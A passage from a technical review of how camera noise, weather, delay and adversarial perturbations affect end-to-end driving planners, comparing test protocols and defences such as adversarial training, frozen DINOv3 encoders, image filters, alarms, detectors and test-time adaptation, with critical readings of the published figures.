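The word "safe" in the definition from *Lost in Fog* is also too strong. At σ = 50, the overall limit, 61% of plans had moved past the 5 m threshold, and the study has no data on collisions or broken traffic rules.

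The severity column is the more useful contribution because a single noise limit per task doesn't show how large the failures are. Stop-signal scenes have a loose limit but the highest share of severe failures of the six tasks, probably because switching between stopping and driving on changes the planned trajectory a lot. But the claim that failures at intersections are rare and large does not fit the published counts. Explanations changed in about 36% of the intersection tests and only 26% of the lane-keeping tests.

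### What ISO 21448 would do with such limits

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from a system that works as designed but performs inadequately in some conditions. It requires developers to state the operational design domain in which they have validated the system. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, developers commonly give a single limit for a hazard such as sensor noise.

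Their proposal would replace it with two entries per task, a noise limit and a severe share. The noise limit would describe the domain, and noise beyond it would count as a triggering condition, a circumstance that can set off hazardous behaviour. The severe share would describe how bad the failures are. A task would pass only if expected noise stayed below its limit and the severe share stayed below a ceiling the developer had chosen in advance.

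With a ceiling of 5%, the system could follow vehicles at noise up to σ = 50 and pass other cars up to σ = 70, but it could not handle stop signals at any noise level because their severe share is 11.8%. The proposal is flawed because the severe share pools all eight corruptions, including fog and noise above the limit, so restricting the car to milder conditions can never lower it. Calculating the share only from tests inside the proposed domain would fix this. The share also leaves out plans that moved far while the explanation stayed the same.

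Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the work as exploratory because no automotive safety standard yet covers driving VLAs. They do not specify what ceiling would be acceptable. Their argument that an operational design domain should state separate limits for different driving tasks is more convincing than the particular numbers.

### Faults outside the image

A closed-loop test cannot hold the scene fixed, so it must instead fix things such as the route, the traffic, the controller and the delay between image and command. Sahu and colleagues reduced that delay to zero by pausing the simulator, which isolates the effect of the image but leaves out the delay present in every real car.

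The *Bench2Drive-Robust* benchmark (2026) tests closed-loop driving under such faults, including delay, errors in the car's estimate of its own state, and camera failure. *SWIFT* (2026) shows how much delay alone can matter by running a driving model on every Bench2Drive route three times for each length of delay. Until each delayed command took effect, the simulated car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake.

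| Delay | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | – |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% |

At 36 km/h, a car travels 5 m in half a second. A half-second delay lowered the score by about 25 points, even with unchanged images. Image changes can also add delay. If noise leads a driving VLA to write a longer explanation, its plan arrives later, and neither an open-loop test nor a simulator that pauses while the model computes would detect the extra delay.

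The network's running time is a poor estimate of the real delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) timed a planner called DriveVA on a real car with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The network took 1.03 seconds, which meets the deadline. But preparing the image took another 0.12 seconds, and processing and publishing the plan took about 0.35 seconds, for a total of roughly 1.5 seconds.

Bench2Drive's 150 m routes are also too short to show all the effects of a lasting disturbance. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that each route contains exactly one safety-critical situation. At 30 km/h, a route takes 18 seconds, which leaves little time for rare errors to occur. Models may also have trained in the same simulated towns, so a good score does not show that they would cope in an unfamiliar one.

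*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) varies up to three of five factors at once in closed-loop tests. The factors are scene, season, weather, time of day and the mix of other road users. If darkness alone lowers a model's score by 5 points and rain alone does the same, the two together might lower it by 10 points or by 40. A test must therefore also measure each condition alone to show whether the combination does more harm than the sum of the separate effects.

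*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) fed altered camera and laser data into the live sensor streams of a full-scale car. Some changes that had little effect on the model's offline scores caused failures on the road, while others that lowered those scores had limited effect on the driving. Tests on recordings therefore cannot replace tests in which the car follows the plan, though they are useful for finding out why a plan changes.

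### Protocols compared

None of these protocols controls everything that matters. A fuller test would run the model twice on each scene's clean image with different random seeds, apply a mild change at several strengths, and add one edit that should change the planned trajectory. It would then repeat the mild change in closed loop, with realistic delay and several drives per setting. Every part except the comparison of seeds on a clean image appears in at least one published protocol.

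| Protocol | Varies | Holds fixed | Measures | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Fog* | Noise, fog and brightness | Recorded scene, car's motion, random seed | Distance between plans, ADE, changed explanations | Seed baseline, collisions, feedback |
| navdream | Visual style of the scene | Intended road layout, reference path | EPDMS | Distance between plans, adjustable strength |
| Liao and colleagues | Camera corruptions and text prompts | Recorded scenes | Distance from human path, collision rate | Distance between plans, feedback |
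| Li and colleagues | Weather effects, blank images, input speed | Recorded scenes | Distance from human path, collisions, kerb contacts | Distance between plans, feedback |
| He and colleagues | Presence, detail and arrangement of visual input | Model and prompt format | Open-loop error, closed-loop safety score | Margins of error, other models |
| Yang and colleagues | Presence of a pedestrian, lighting | Rest of the scene, input speed within each pair | $F$, $I$, clearance from the pedestrian | Several lighting strengths, seed baseline, feedback |
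| Priyadershi and Frtunikj, by task | Noise strength for the limits, all eight corruptions for severity | Recorded scene, driving task | Noise limit, share of severe movements | Collisions, severity within the limit |
| Sahu and colleagues | Blur, interference and small digital changes | Route, zero computing delay | Driving score, distance from lane centre | Repeated drives, random-noise control |
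| *SWIFT*, delay test | Delay before each command | Routes, unaltered images | Driving score, success rate | Image changes |
| Mallak and Maalouf | Up to three of five environmental factors | Remaining factors | Closed-loop performance | Sensor noise, delay |
| *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* | 72 camera and laser perturbations | Set of perturbations across model, hardware and car tests | Model scores, driving behaviour | Exact repeats of a real drive |

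## Can training make plans steadier?

Training can make plans much steadier when the appearance of a scene changes. Planners built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder lost about 1% of their score on navdream's restyled scenes, while the original planners lost 6% to 10%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on image changes computed to worsen its performance, makes attacks less damaging but can make plans worse on ordinary images. Other recent training methods raise benchmark scores, but their published results don't show whether the plans are steadier.

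### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training first searches for the perturbation that makes the error on each image as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(I_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

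Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_i$ for the correct output and $\mathcal L$ for the error. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a deep network, so training approximates it with a few gradient steps, as an attacker would. With five steps, each weight update takes roughly six passes through the network instead of one.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to UniAD and VAD in what they describe as the first adversarial training for end-to-end driving models. Their method, MA²T, adds noise both to the camera images and inside the model. In UniAD the internal noise enters at four links between modules: tracking to motion forecasting, mapping to motion forecasting, motion forecasting to occupancy prediction, and motion forecasting to planning. All the noise is chosen to increase the sum of the modules' losses. They got less protection when they chose each noise to increase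 the nearest module's loss, or all of them to increase the planning loss.

MA²T also changes how much each module's loss counts during training. Every 100 batches it divides each module's latest loss by the one before, which gives a ratio $R_j$ that is high if the loss is falling slowly. It then updates the weight $W_j$ of module $j$:

$$W_j \leftarrow 0.2\,W_j + 0.8\,\frac{n\,e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad z_j=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

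where $n$ is the number of modules, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios. Modules that improve slowly therefore get more weight.

This second part may contribute little. The weights start at 1 and change very little, to a reported 1.023 for planning, 1.009 for tracking and 0.981 for mapping. Removing the scheme reportedly raised UniAD's planning error under attack from 1.23 m to 1.31 m. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the full method's error is 1.72 m under what appears to be the same attack and 1.28 m even on clean images.

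The table shows the mean distance, in metres, from the recorded path. The "conventional" column gives the range across four older adversarial training methods, which change only the images.

| Test | UniAD, original | UniAD, conventional | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, original | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 1.08 | 1.38–1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| One gradient step | 2.18 | 1.30–1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
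| PGD, limit on each pixel | 2.43 | 1.99–2.28 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PGD, limit on the summed change | 1.56 | 1.60–1.70 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks | 2.55 | 2.15–2.68 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

MA²T cut UniAD's error under the strongest attack by 0.77 m but raised its error on unaltered images by 0.20 m. It would therefore lower the average error over a drive only if an attacker altered more than about one image in five. MA²T did better than conventional training against most attacks, but all four older methods had lower errors against the single gradient step.

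Training can also make plans steadier without making them more accurate. Under the attack that limited the summed change, UniAD's error was 1.55 m with MA²T and 1.56 m without it. The attack added 0.27 m to the error of the MA²T-trained model and 0.48 m to that of the original, but the trained model had a higher error on clean images.

The VAD results are hard to believe. After MA²T, VAD's plans were closer to the recorded path under some attacks than on unaltered images, by up to 0.19 m. With attack images computed on UniAD, the error was only 0.72 m, compared with 1.08 m on unaltered images. An attack should not improve plans this much, so the 1.08 m figure may be a mistake, and the effect of the training on VAD's accuracy with unaltered images is unknown.

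Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence, adding noise at every link to disrupt the final plan. MA²T cut UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 m to 2.5 m. The remaining error is still about twice the error without an attack. The size of the perturbations is also unclear, because the limit for images is given without a unit, as 0.8 in training and 0.2 in the tests. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.8 would obscure most of the picture, so the scale is probably different.

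Some of the protection carried over to disturbances absent from training. Zhang and colleagues tested UniAD with altered contrast, frost, snow, spatter and two kinds of random noise. On average, the error was 0.15 m lower with MA²T than with the original model. But MA²T increased the error on clean images by 0.20 m, so it would reduce the average error overall only if such disturbances were present in more than half of all driving.

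In a closed-loop test in CARLA, adding one fixed noise pattern to every image lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. After MA²T training, VAD's score under attack was 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in its text, so the training recovered either most of the loss or almost none of it. UniAD had lost only 1.5 points, so there was little to recover. The test did not run the trained models on clean images, so it can't show whether the training lowers closed-loop scores when there is no attack.

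MA²T is a starting point for adversarial training of driving models, but its results don't show how well the approach works for newer planners. The main DERAIL experiments attacked candidate-scoring planners but didn't include adversarially trained versions of them. Training time is an obstacle to such tests, since one pass through the training data took a whole day for UniAD on eight data-centre GPUs. The training methods from 2025 and 2026 discussed below avoid the computationally intensive search for a worst case.

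### Rotated views and a second copy of the model

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. *DriveSuprim*, a candidate-scoring planner, uses it to correct an imbalance in NAVSIM, where only 8% of the recorded paths turn by more than 30 degrees. For each scene, it draws a random angle of up to 30 degrees to either side, joins the images from neighbouring cameras into a panorama and crops a window shifted by that angle. The cropped image looks roughly as if the car were pointing in another direction, so DriveSuprim rotates the recorded path to match.

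Training a model to handle rotated views differs from training it to keep the same plan despite noise or haze. When the view rotates, the correct path relative to the car changes, so the model has to change its plan.

DriveSuprim combines the rotated views with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from another copy of itself. The student copy learns by gradient steps from both original and rotated views. The teacher copy receives only original views, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The teacher's scores soften the labels, which otherwise treat a candidate path as simply safe or unsafe. If $y$ is the true label of a candidate and $s$ the teacher's score, the softened label is

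$$\hat y = y + \mathrm{clip}(s-y,\,-0.15,\,0.15),$$

where "clip" limits the correction to 0.15 in either direction. A safe path with a true label of 1 and a teacher score of 0.7 gets the label 0.85. After training, the teacher does the driving.

Leaving out the rotated views lowered DriveSuprim's EPDMS from 87.1 to 86.4, and leaving out self-distillation lowered it to 85.6. Most of the gain from self-distillation probably doesn't come from the softened scores, because the planner still reached 86.8 when the developers set the limit of 0.15 to zero, which leaves the scores unchanged. The teacher's averaged weights are a more likely cause, along with a separate adjustment that moves the recorded path up to 1 m towards the teacher's path.

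These results show no drop in performance on clean images, but the paper does not test robustness to corruptions such as noise, fog or changed light. In its review of earlier work, the paper calls itself the first to explore corruption-based augmentation for end-to-end driving, yet the only augmentation it describes is rotation. The whole system beat an earlier planner by 2.9 points on left turns and 2.0 on right turns, compared with 0.9 on nearly straight roads. The larger gains on turns fit the purpose of the rotated views, but they are little evidence of robustness to disturbances absent from training.

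A small change to DriveSuprim's method would address trajectory fragility directly: the teacher could score the clean image while the student scores a noisy version of it. Mild noise does not change the correct plan, so the teacher's scores would be a suitable target for both images. DriveSuprim does not do this. For rotated views, the candidates would have to be matched to the new direction before its teacher's scores could serve as targets.

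Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that augmentation partly protects another planner, GTRS-Aug, against adversarial patches, but their results are not good evidence of this. They rely on one recording, apparently with only 12 scenes, in which GTRS-Aug lost 10.2% of its score, the least of the four planners. Over all the recordings they tested, it lost more than twice as much as the other two GTRS planners. It also lost 73% under the attack on the whole front image.

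### A frozen image encoder

To make plans steadier, *The Constant Eye* replaces a planner's image encoder with DINOv3, a large network trained without human labels to extract general image features. A small adapter shortens DINOv3's lists of features, combines information from neighbouring parts of the image and passes the result to the planning head. Training on driving data changes the adapter and the planning head but leaves DINOv3's weights fixed.

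Wang and colleagues reason that an encoder trained on one driving dataset can learn shortcuts based on how the roads in that dataset look. A frozen encoder can't learn these shortcuts, so the planning head must use features that already stay similar when the appearance changes.

They compared this remedy with domain randomisation, which trains the original planner on restyled scenes as well as ordinary ones. They trained the randomised planners on five navdream styles and tested all planners on the other five. The table shows how many EPDMS points each planner lost on the restyled scenes compared with the original ones.

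| Planner | Original training | Domain randomisation | Frozen DINOv3 | Share of loss removed by frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF (regression) | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 89% |
| DiffusionDrive (diffusion) | 6.9 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 91% |
| GTRS-Dense (candidate scoring) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 88% |

The frozen encoder removed about nine tenths of the drop in score for every type of planner, with almost no loss on ordinary images. On the unaltered navdream scenes, LTF's score rose by 1.2 points, DiffusionDrive's did not change and GTRS-Dense's fell by 0.1. On NAVSIM's full test set, all three improved, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

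Freezing the encoder matters too, not just choosing a strong one. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of LTF with a smaller DINOv3, one with the encoder frozen and one with it trainable. Both scored 86.4 on the original navdream scenes, but on the restyled scenes the frozen version lost 1.9 points and the trainable version lost 6.5. The trainable version scored 0.4 points higher on the full test set, so a developer who looked only at the standard benchmark would have chosen the planner that was more sensitive to restyling.

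This is the best evidence among these methods that robustness carries over to unfamiliar conditions, because the planners with DINOv3 had not trained on any of the restyled images. But DINOv3 itself had trained on a huge collection of pictures that probably included snow and dusk, so the styles may have been new only to the planning head and not to the encoder. The robustness gained from domain randomisation carried over only partly, even though the same image generator had made the styles used for training and testing.

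As with the other navdream results, the scores don't measure how far the plans moved. The experiment also doesn't include computed attacks, and a driving model could be more vulnerable to these if a company uses a public encoder unchanged.

### Copying good features without freezing the encoder

A large encoder also makes a planner slower. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested a way to avoid this cost. Their method, ViRA, keeps the planner's own encoder and trains it to produce features that resemble those of a frozen vision model:

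$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{planner}} + \lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{spatial}} + \lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{scene}}.$$

The spatial term compares which parts of the image each model relates to one another, and the scene term compares their summaries of the whole view. After training, the developers discard the large model. A modified version of RAP, a planner that scores candidate plans, reached an EPDMS of 83.7 this way. It has 69 million parameters and takes 20 milliseconds per plan. With DINOv3 as its encoder instead, it reached 83.8 but had 351 million parameters and took 65 milliseconds.

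The extra features raised TransFuser's score on standard tests from 83.6 to 89.0 and RAP's from 72.8 to 83.7. Aligning the same planners with a randomly initialised model instead lowered the scores by 1.6 and 1.7 points, so the gain depends on what the vision model has learned. The choice of vision model mattered less for planners that also trained to detect objects and map the road. Across five vision models, TransFuser's results differed by 0.5 points with this extra training and by 2.7 points without it.

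The reported gain for DiffusionDrive, from 84.5 to 91.9, is less reliable. Its progress term rises from 87.5 to 98.2, but the two values were probably calculated differently. The human driver's progress is 97.8 in this study and 87.4 in *DriveSuprim*, although both use the same benchmark. Given the weights in EPDMS, the increase in progress accounts for about 3 of the 7.4 points gained. The same problem affects the study's best planner, which scores 92.3 and leads the next one by 1.9 points. If its progress were 88, close to the value for most of its competitors, it would score about 89 and lose the lead.

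None of the main experiments keeps a scene fixed while changing its light, weather or noise. The nearest evidence comes from HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs. On its 100-point scale, planners trained only on NAVSIM scored 2.7 to 6.4 points higher with ViRA. This suggests that the gains carry over to unfamiliar images, but the streets and traffic situations also differ. In the hardest group of scenarios, TransFuser's score fell from 10.9 to 9.9 with ViRA.

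The experiment with the adjustable DINOv3 gives reason to doubt that ViRA makes plans as steady as a frozen encoder does, because ViRA also lets the planner's encoder adapt to the driving data. The additional loss keeps the encoder's features close to the vision model's on training images, but it does not ensure that they stay close in heavy snow, which the planner has never seen. Running the ViRA planners on navdream would show whether they stay close.

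### Smoother networks and wider margins

The analysis behind DERAIL suggests two other targets for training. A candidate-scoring planner switches paths more easily if its scores are very sensitive to the image, or if the best safe path outscores the others by only a small margin. Training could reduce that sensitivity or widen the margin. Bouzidi and colleagues instead recommend adding a safety filter after the scoring step.

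A smoothness constraint can be an extra loss that penalises movement between the clean and the perturbed output, such as

$$\lambda\,\lVert f(I+\delta)-f(I)\rVert^2 .$$

In a planner that chooses among scored candidate paths, a training penalty on output changes would have to apply to the scores, because the chosen path changes in jumps. Training can also limit how much each layer enlarges a difference between inputs, which lowers the Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

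Too much smoothness could keep a planner from reacting enough to real dangers. With a Lipschitz constant of 20 m, as in the earlier example, an attack of 8 grey levels can move a regression planner's path by at most 0.63 m. But if a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the background by only 10 grey levels, the pedestrian can move the path by at most 0.78 m, which may be too little to stop in time. In daylight, with a difference of 150 levels, the limit would be almost 12 m.

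Margin training would add a penalty whenever an unsafe path comes within a distance $m$ of the best safe path's score:

$$\sum_{v\ \text{unsafe}}\max\big(0,\; m-(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_v)\big).$$

A network could meet the margin requirement just by scaling up all its scores. The scores would then also respond more strongly to changes in the image, so the smallest perturbation that can switch the chosen path would stay the same. Margin training therefore also needs a smoothness constraint, which limits how much a small image change can alter the scores. The training should not force a margin between near-identical safe paths.

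DriveSuprim's second round of scoring comes closest to this idea because it trains the planner to tell good paths from similar bad ones. But the paper does not measure the margins between their scores, and its softened labels may make those margins narrower because they can reduce the gap between the labels of a safe and an unsafe path from 1 to 0.7.

None of the training methods above imposes an explicit smoothness or margin condition. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked the planners as released, so their results don't show how much either condition would help. A direct test would be to retrain one GTRS planner with each condition separately and with both together, then measure each version's clean score and repeat the DERAIL attack and a random-noise test.

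Unlike training on examples, a smoothness bound covers every pattern within the pixel limit, including those that never occurred in training. It is much less useful for ordinary changes of light. Darkening an image to 0.4 of its brightness lowers a white pixel from 255 to 102. With the same constant of 20 m, the bound would still allow the plan to move by 12 m.

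## Can a fault be caught or corrected while the car is driving?

Engineers can also add defences that work during the drive. These can filter the camera image, warn that something is wrong with it, adjust the model to new conditions or check the finished plan. The results so far are modest. Standard image filters barely helped Alpamayo R1. A method that adjusts the model as it drives recovered about a third of the path accuracy lost to severe noise. But in most of its tests a human had driven the car, which probably makes the method look better than it would in a car that drives itself.

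### Filtering the image

Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied six ordinary filters to the corrupted images before Alpamayo R1 received them. Gaussian filters replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and median filters use the middle value. A bilateral filter preserves edges by averaging only pixels of similar brightness. JPEG compression discards fine detail. The table gives the mean distance in metres between the plans from the clean and corrupted images, measured as a norm over the whole trajectory.

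| Filter | Fog | Darkness | Noise, σ = 30 | Noise, σ = 70 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.7 | – |
| Bilateral | 21.2 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 pixels | 20.9 | 21.4 | 20.8 | 23.0 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian, 5 × 5 pixels | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| JPEG compression | 20.3 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| Median, 3 × 3 pixels | 20.8 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
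| Median, 5 × 5 pixels | 21.0 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 23.5 | 0.3 |

The average gains are 4 to 9 cm per waypoint, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is unsurprising for darkness and fog, because none of these filters brightens an image or removes haze. Multiplying the darkened pixel values by 2.5 would undo nearly all of the darkening, but the study did not try it.

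With pixel noise of σ = 70, plans made from filtered images moved 23.0 m, compared with 21.6 m for plans made from unfiltered images at σ = 30. The two distances should be about the same, because a common 3 × 3 Gaussian filter reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to three eighths of its original value, in this case from 70 to about 26. The filter also blurs the scene and leaves coarser noise behind, which may explain part of the gap.

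Another possibility is that most of the movement in this test did not come from the corruption. The unfiltered distances are nearly the same for all four corruptions and about twice the mean in the main experiment. A new random seed in each run could produce this pattern, and no filter could prevent that movement. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not give the number of scenes in this test.

### Do filters help the worst scenes?

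Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that filtering reduced the deviation by 9.8 m where the unfiltered plan had moved more than 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m where that plan had moved less than 10 m. They conclude that a car should filter its images only when the degradation is severe.

A filter with no effect could produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. A scene's deviation depends partly on chance, such as whether the noise led the model to a different word or path. On average, chance increased the largest deviations, so those scenes would tend to deviate less in any second run, filtered or not, and the scenes with the smallest deviations would tend to deviate more.

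Let $\mu$ be the mean deviation and $\rho$ the correlation between a scene's deviations in two runs. If the filter does nothing on average, a scene with deviation $D$ in the first run has an expected deviation in the second run of roughly

$$D' = \mu + \rho\,(D-\mu).$$

The average unfiltered deviation is about 22 m. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.54$, a group that averaged 5 m in the first run would rise by 7.8 m, and a group that averaged 43 m would fall by 9.7 m, both close to the reported changes. The paper doesn't give the correlation or the group averages. The values here were chosen to fit, so the calculation shows only that a useless filter could produce the reported changes.

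Resetting the random seed does not remove the problem, because the filter slightly changes the image, which can make the same random draw produce a different word.

A good control would compare two unfiltered runs, each with freshly drawn noise. If the worst scenes in the first run also improve by about 10 m in the second, the improvement cannot be attributed to the filter. Without this control, the data are not enough to establish that the filter helps badly affected scenes or harms mildly affected ones. A car also could not directly select the badly affected scenes for filtering, because it would need the clean image to know how far its plan had moved.

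### An alarm based on changed explanations

The second defence in the same paper is an alarm that sounds when corruption changes the model's written explanation. A plan counts as unsafe if it moves past the 5 m threshold. Recall is the share of unsafe plans that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other plans that do. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

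| | Noise, σ = 10 | Noise, σ = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.787 | 0.633 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.041 | 0.271 |
| Unsafe plans caught | about 295 of 375 | about 892 of 1,409 |
| False alarms | about 66 of 1,621 | about 159 of 587 |

The alarm works fairly well in mild noise but misses more than a third of the unsafe plans in severe noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that at least 79% of its alarms are correct under every corruption. That figure is less impressive in severe noise, where 71% of all plans are past the threshold, so an alarm that always sounded would be correct 71% of the time, compared with 85% for this one.

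The main obstacle to using the alarm in a moving car is that it compares two explanations, one of which comes from a clean copy of the image. The car has no such copy, and if it did, it could plan from that instead. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest two substitutes, which they have not tested. The first compares the explanations of successive frames and warns when the explanation changes suddenly but the scene does not. It could miss slowly thickening fog, because the explanation may be wrong in the same way from one frame to the next. The second trains a small classifier to use only the explanation to predict large deviations. The classifier would have to find signs of a fault in text that is worded as confidently for corrupted images as for clean ones.

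Another suggested check is probing, in which the car would add a disturbance to the current image and see whether the model's explanation changes. This doesn't require a clean copy of the image, and a change would suggest that the model is close to switching between two interpretations of the scene. But the model can be wrong even if its explanation stays the same. Each probe would also take Alpamayo R1 another 8 to 15 seconds to compute.

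### Recognising an altered image

Sahu and colleagues built a detector, AD², that needs only the camera images, not access to the driving model. It receives two images from each of three cameras, the current one and one from 0.05 seconds earlier. A small convolutional network condenses each image to 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. An undisturbed scene should be consistent across cameras and change little between the two images. The last layer labels the current images as clean or as showing one of the three disturbances studied: blur, interference stripes or a faint digital change.

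The detector AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, on a route that was not in its training data. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, which is negligible next to the 50 milliseconds between images. An earlier detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate and took 0.26 milliseconds.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute, far too many if each one triggers an emergency stop.

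A bigger weakness is that AD² was tested only on the three disturbances it had trained on, so its accuracy on dust, low sun or an unfamiliar attack is unknown. The paper's comparison suggests that disturbances are hard to detect without training on them, especially when they are mild. A method trained only on clean images could pick out blurred images, but it could not tell images with the faint digital changes from clean ones.

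Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. That is reasonable for blur and interference, but not for the digital attack, in which software sets every pixel value.

The detector was tested on recorded images, and the car's response was left to later work. One option is to switch to a backup controller that parks the car. The car could also discard flagged images and use the last clean one if a disturbance affects only every fourth image. At 72 km/h, the car travels 1 m in the 0.05 seconds between images, so the last clean image would be only slightly out of date. If the disturbance affects every image, the car has no clean image to use and must rely on other sensors or stop.

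### Adjusting the model as it drives

Test-time adaptation changes some of a model's weights during the drive, without being given the correct plan. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* presents a version called P²-TTA. It adjusts only the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, which rescale the features between other parts of the network. In UniAD, these are 30,208 of 131.8 million parameters. For each new frame, the method takes six steps:

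1. It measures how unsure the model's perception is. An output with probability $q$ has the entropy $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.5$ and zero when the model is certain. The first loss is the average entropy.
2. It runs the model again on the previous frame and compares the position planned for the present moment with the car's actual position. The squared distance is the second loss.
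3. It adds the two losses and takes one gradient step to reduce the sum.
4. It limits every adjusted value to within 0.005 of a moving average of its earlier values.
5. It repeats the comparison in step 2 with the new values. If the old plan now comes closer to the actual position, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous values.
6. It updates the moving average and plans with the resulting model.

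The paper measures success by the recovery rate, the share of the added error that adaptation removes:

$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{E_{\text{corrupted}}-E_{\text{adapted}}}{E_{\text{corrupted}}-E_{\text{clean}}}\times 100\%.$$

Severity-5 noise raised UniAD's mean distance from the recorded path from 0.94 m to 1.38 m. Adaptation lowered it to 1.25 m, removing 0.13 m of the added 0.44 m, a recovery rate of 29.5%. The table gives the nuScenes results for all six models.

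| Model | Path error: clean | With noise | Adapted | Recovery | Collision rate: noise → adapted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.29 m | 4.60 m | 34.3% | 5.13% → 4.03% | 31.3% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 1.25 m | 29.5% | 0.95% → 0.72% | 34.8% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.80 m | 0.76 m | 18.2% | 0.31% → 0.28% | 12.5% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 m | 1.50 m | 1.40 m | 26.5% | 1.30% → 0.85% | 45.5% |
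| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.77 m | 0.74 m | 15.0% | 0.29% → 0.23% | 28.6% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 0.63 m | 94.8% | 0.25% → 0.23% | 27.3% |

The average recovery is 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions. The path error average falls to 24.7% without CoIRL-AD, for which noise had added only 0.02 m. On NAVSIM, where the method can make only one update before the plan, seven planners recovered an average of 9.3% of their lost PDMS, and none gained more than 0.8 points.

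### A correction that follows the human driver

In nuScenes, the car's "actual position" in step 2 was recorded while a human drove with a clear view of the road. The second loss therefore pulls the model towards the human's driving. This loss uses only positions up to the present, but a good driver's recent path helps predict where the car should go next.

A self-driving car gets no such help, because its own plan determines its actual position. Suppose glare makes the plan drift to the left and the car follows it closely. The planned and actual positions then agree, so the loss is near zero even though the plan is wrong.

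In an experiment on UniAD with all the safeguards in place, the position loss alone recovered 20.2% of the path error, while the perception loss alone recovered 1.4%. Without the safeguards, they recovered 13.6% and 11.4%. A self-driving car might therefore lose much of the benefit for path accuracy, though probably not all of it. With the safeguards, the perception loss also recovered 18.9% of the added collisions, whereas the position loss slightly increased collisions.

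### Closed-loop results and mild disturbances

Closed-loop tests avoid this problem because the model does the driving. The P²-TTA team ran five models on ten Bench2Drive routes under severity-5 noise.

| Model | Driving score: clean | With noise | Adapted | Routes with a collision: noise → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 7 → 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 7 → 6 |
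| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 8 → 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 7 → 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 4 → 3 |

All five scores improved, but where the team had tried several configurations, it reported the one with the best adapted score. The paper does not give the number of configurations. If the team had tried three per model and adaptation made no difference, the best of three drives would still beat the single unadapted drive three times out of four, and all five models would appear to improve 24% of the time. Every collision rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a single drive per route. The results are encouraging, but repeated drives with one fixed configuration would be much better evidence.

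The paper has no separate result for mild noise or haze. Its main tests of noise, fog, snow and brightness all use severity 5. One test on UniAD covers levels 1 to 5, but it combines motion blur with errors in the car's measured position and heading. Even at level 1, the path error was 1.62 m, more than severity-5 image noise caused. Adaptation removed 70% of the added error at level 1 and none at level 5, where the measured position was typically off by metres and no longer useful as a reference. Another test gradually strengthens and weakens a contrast change, but the paper reports only the average. On clean images, adaptation lowered the path error of five models by an average of 1.9%, so it seems to do little harm when nothing is wrong.

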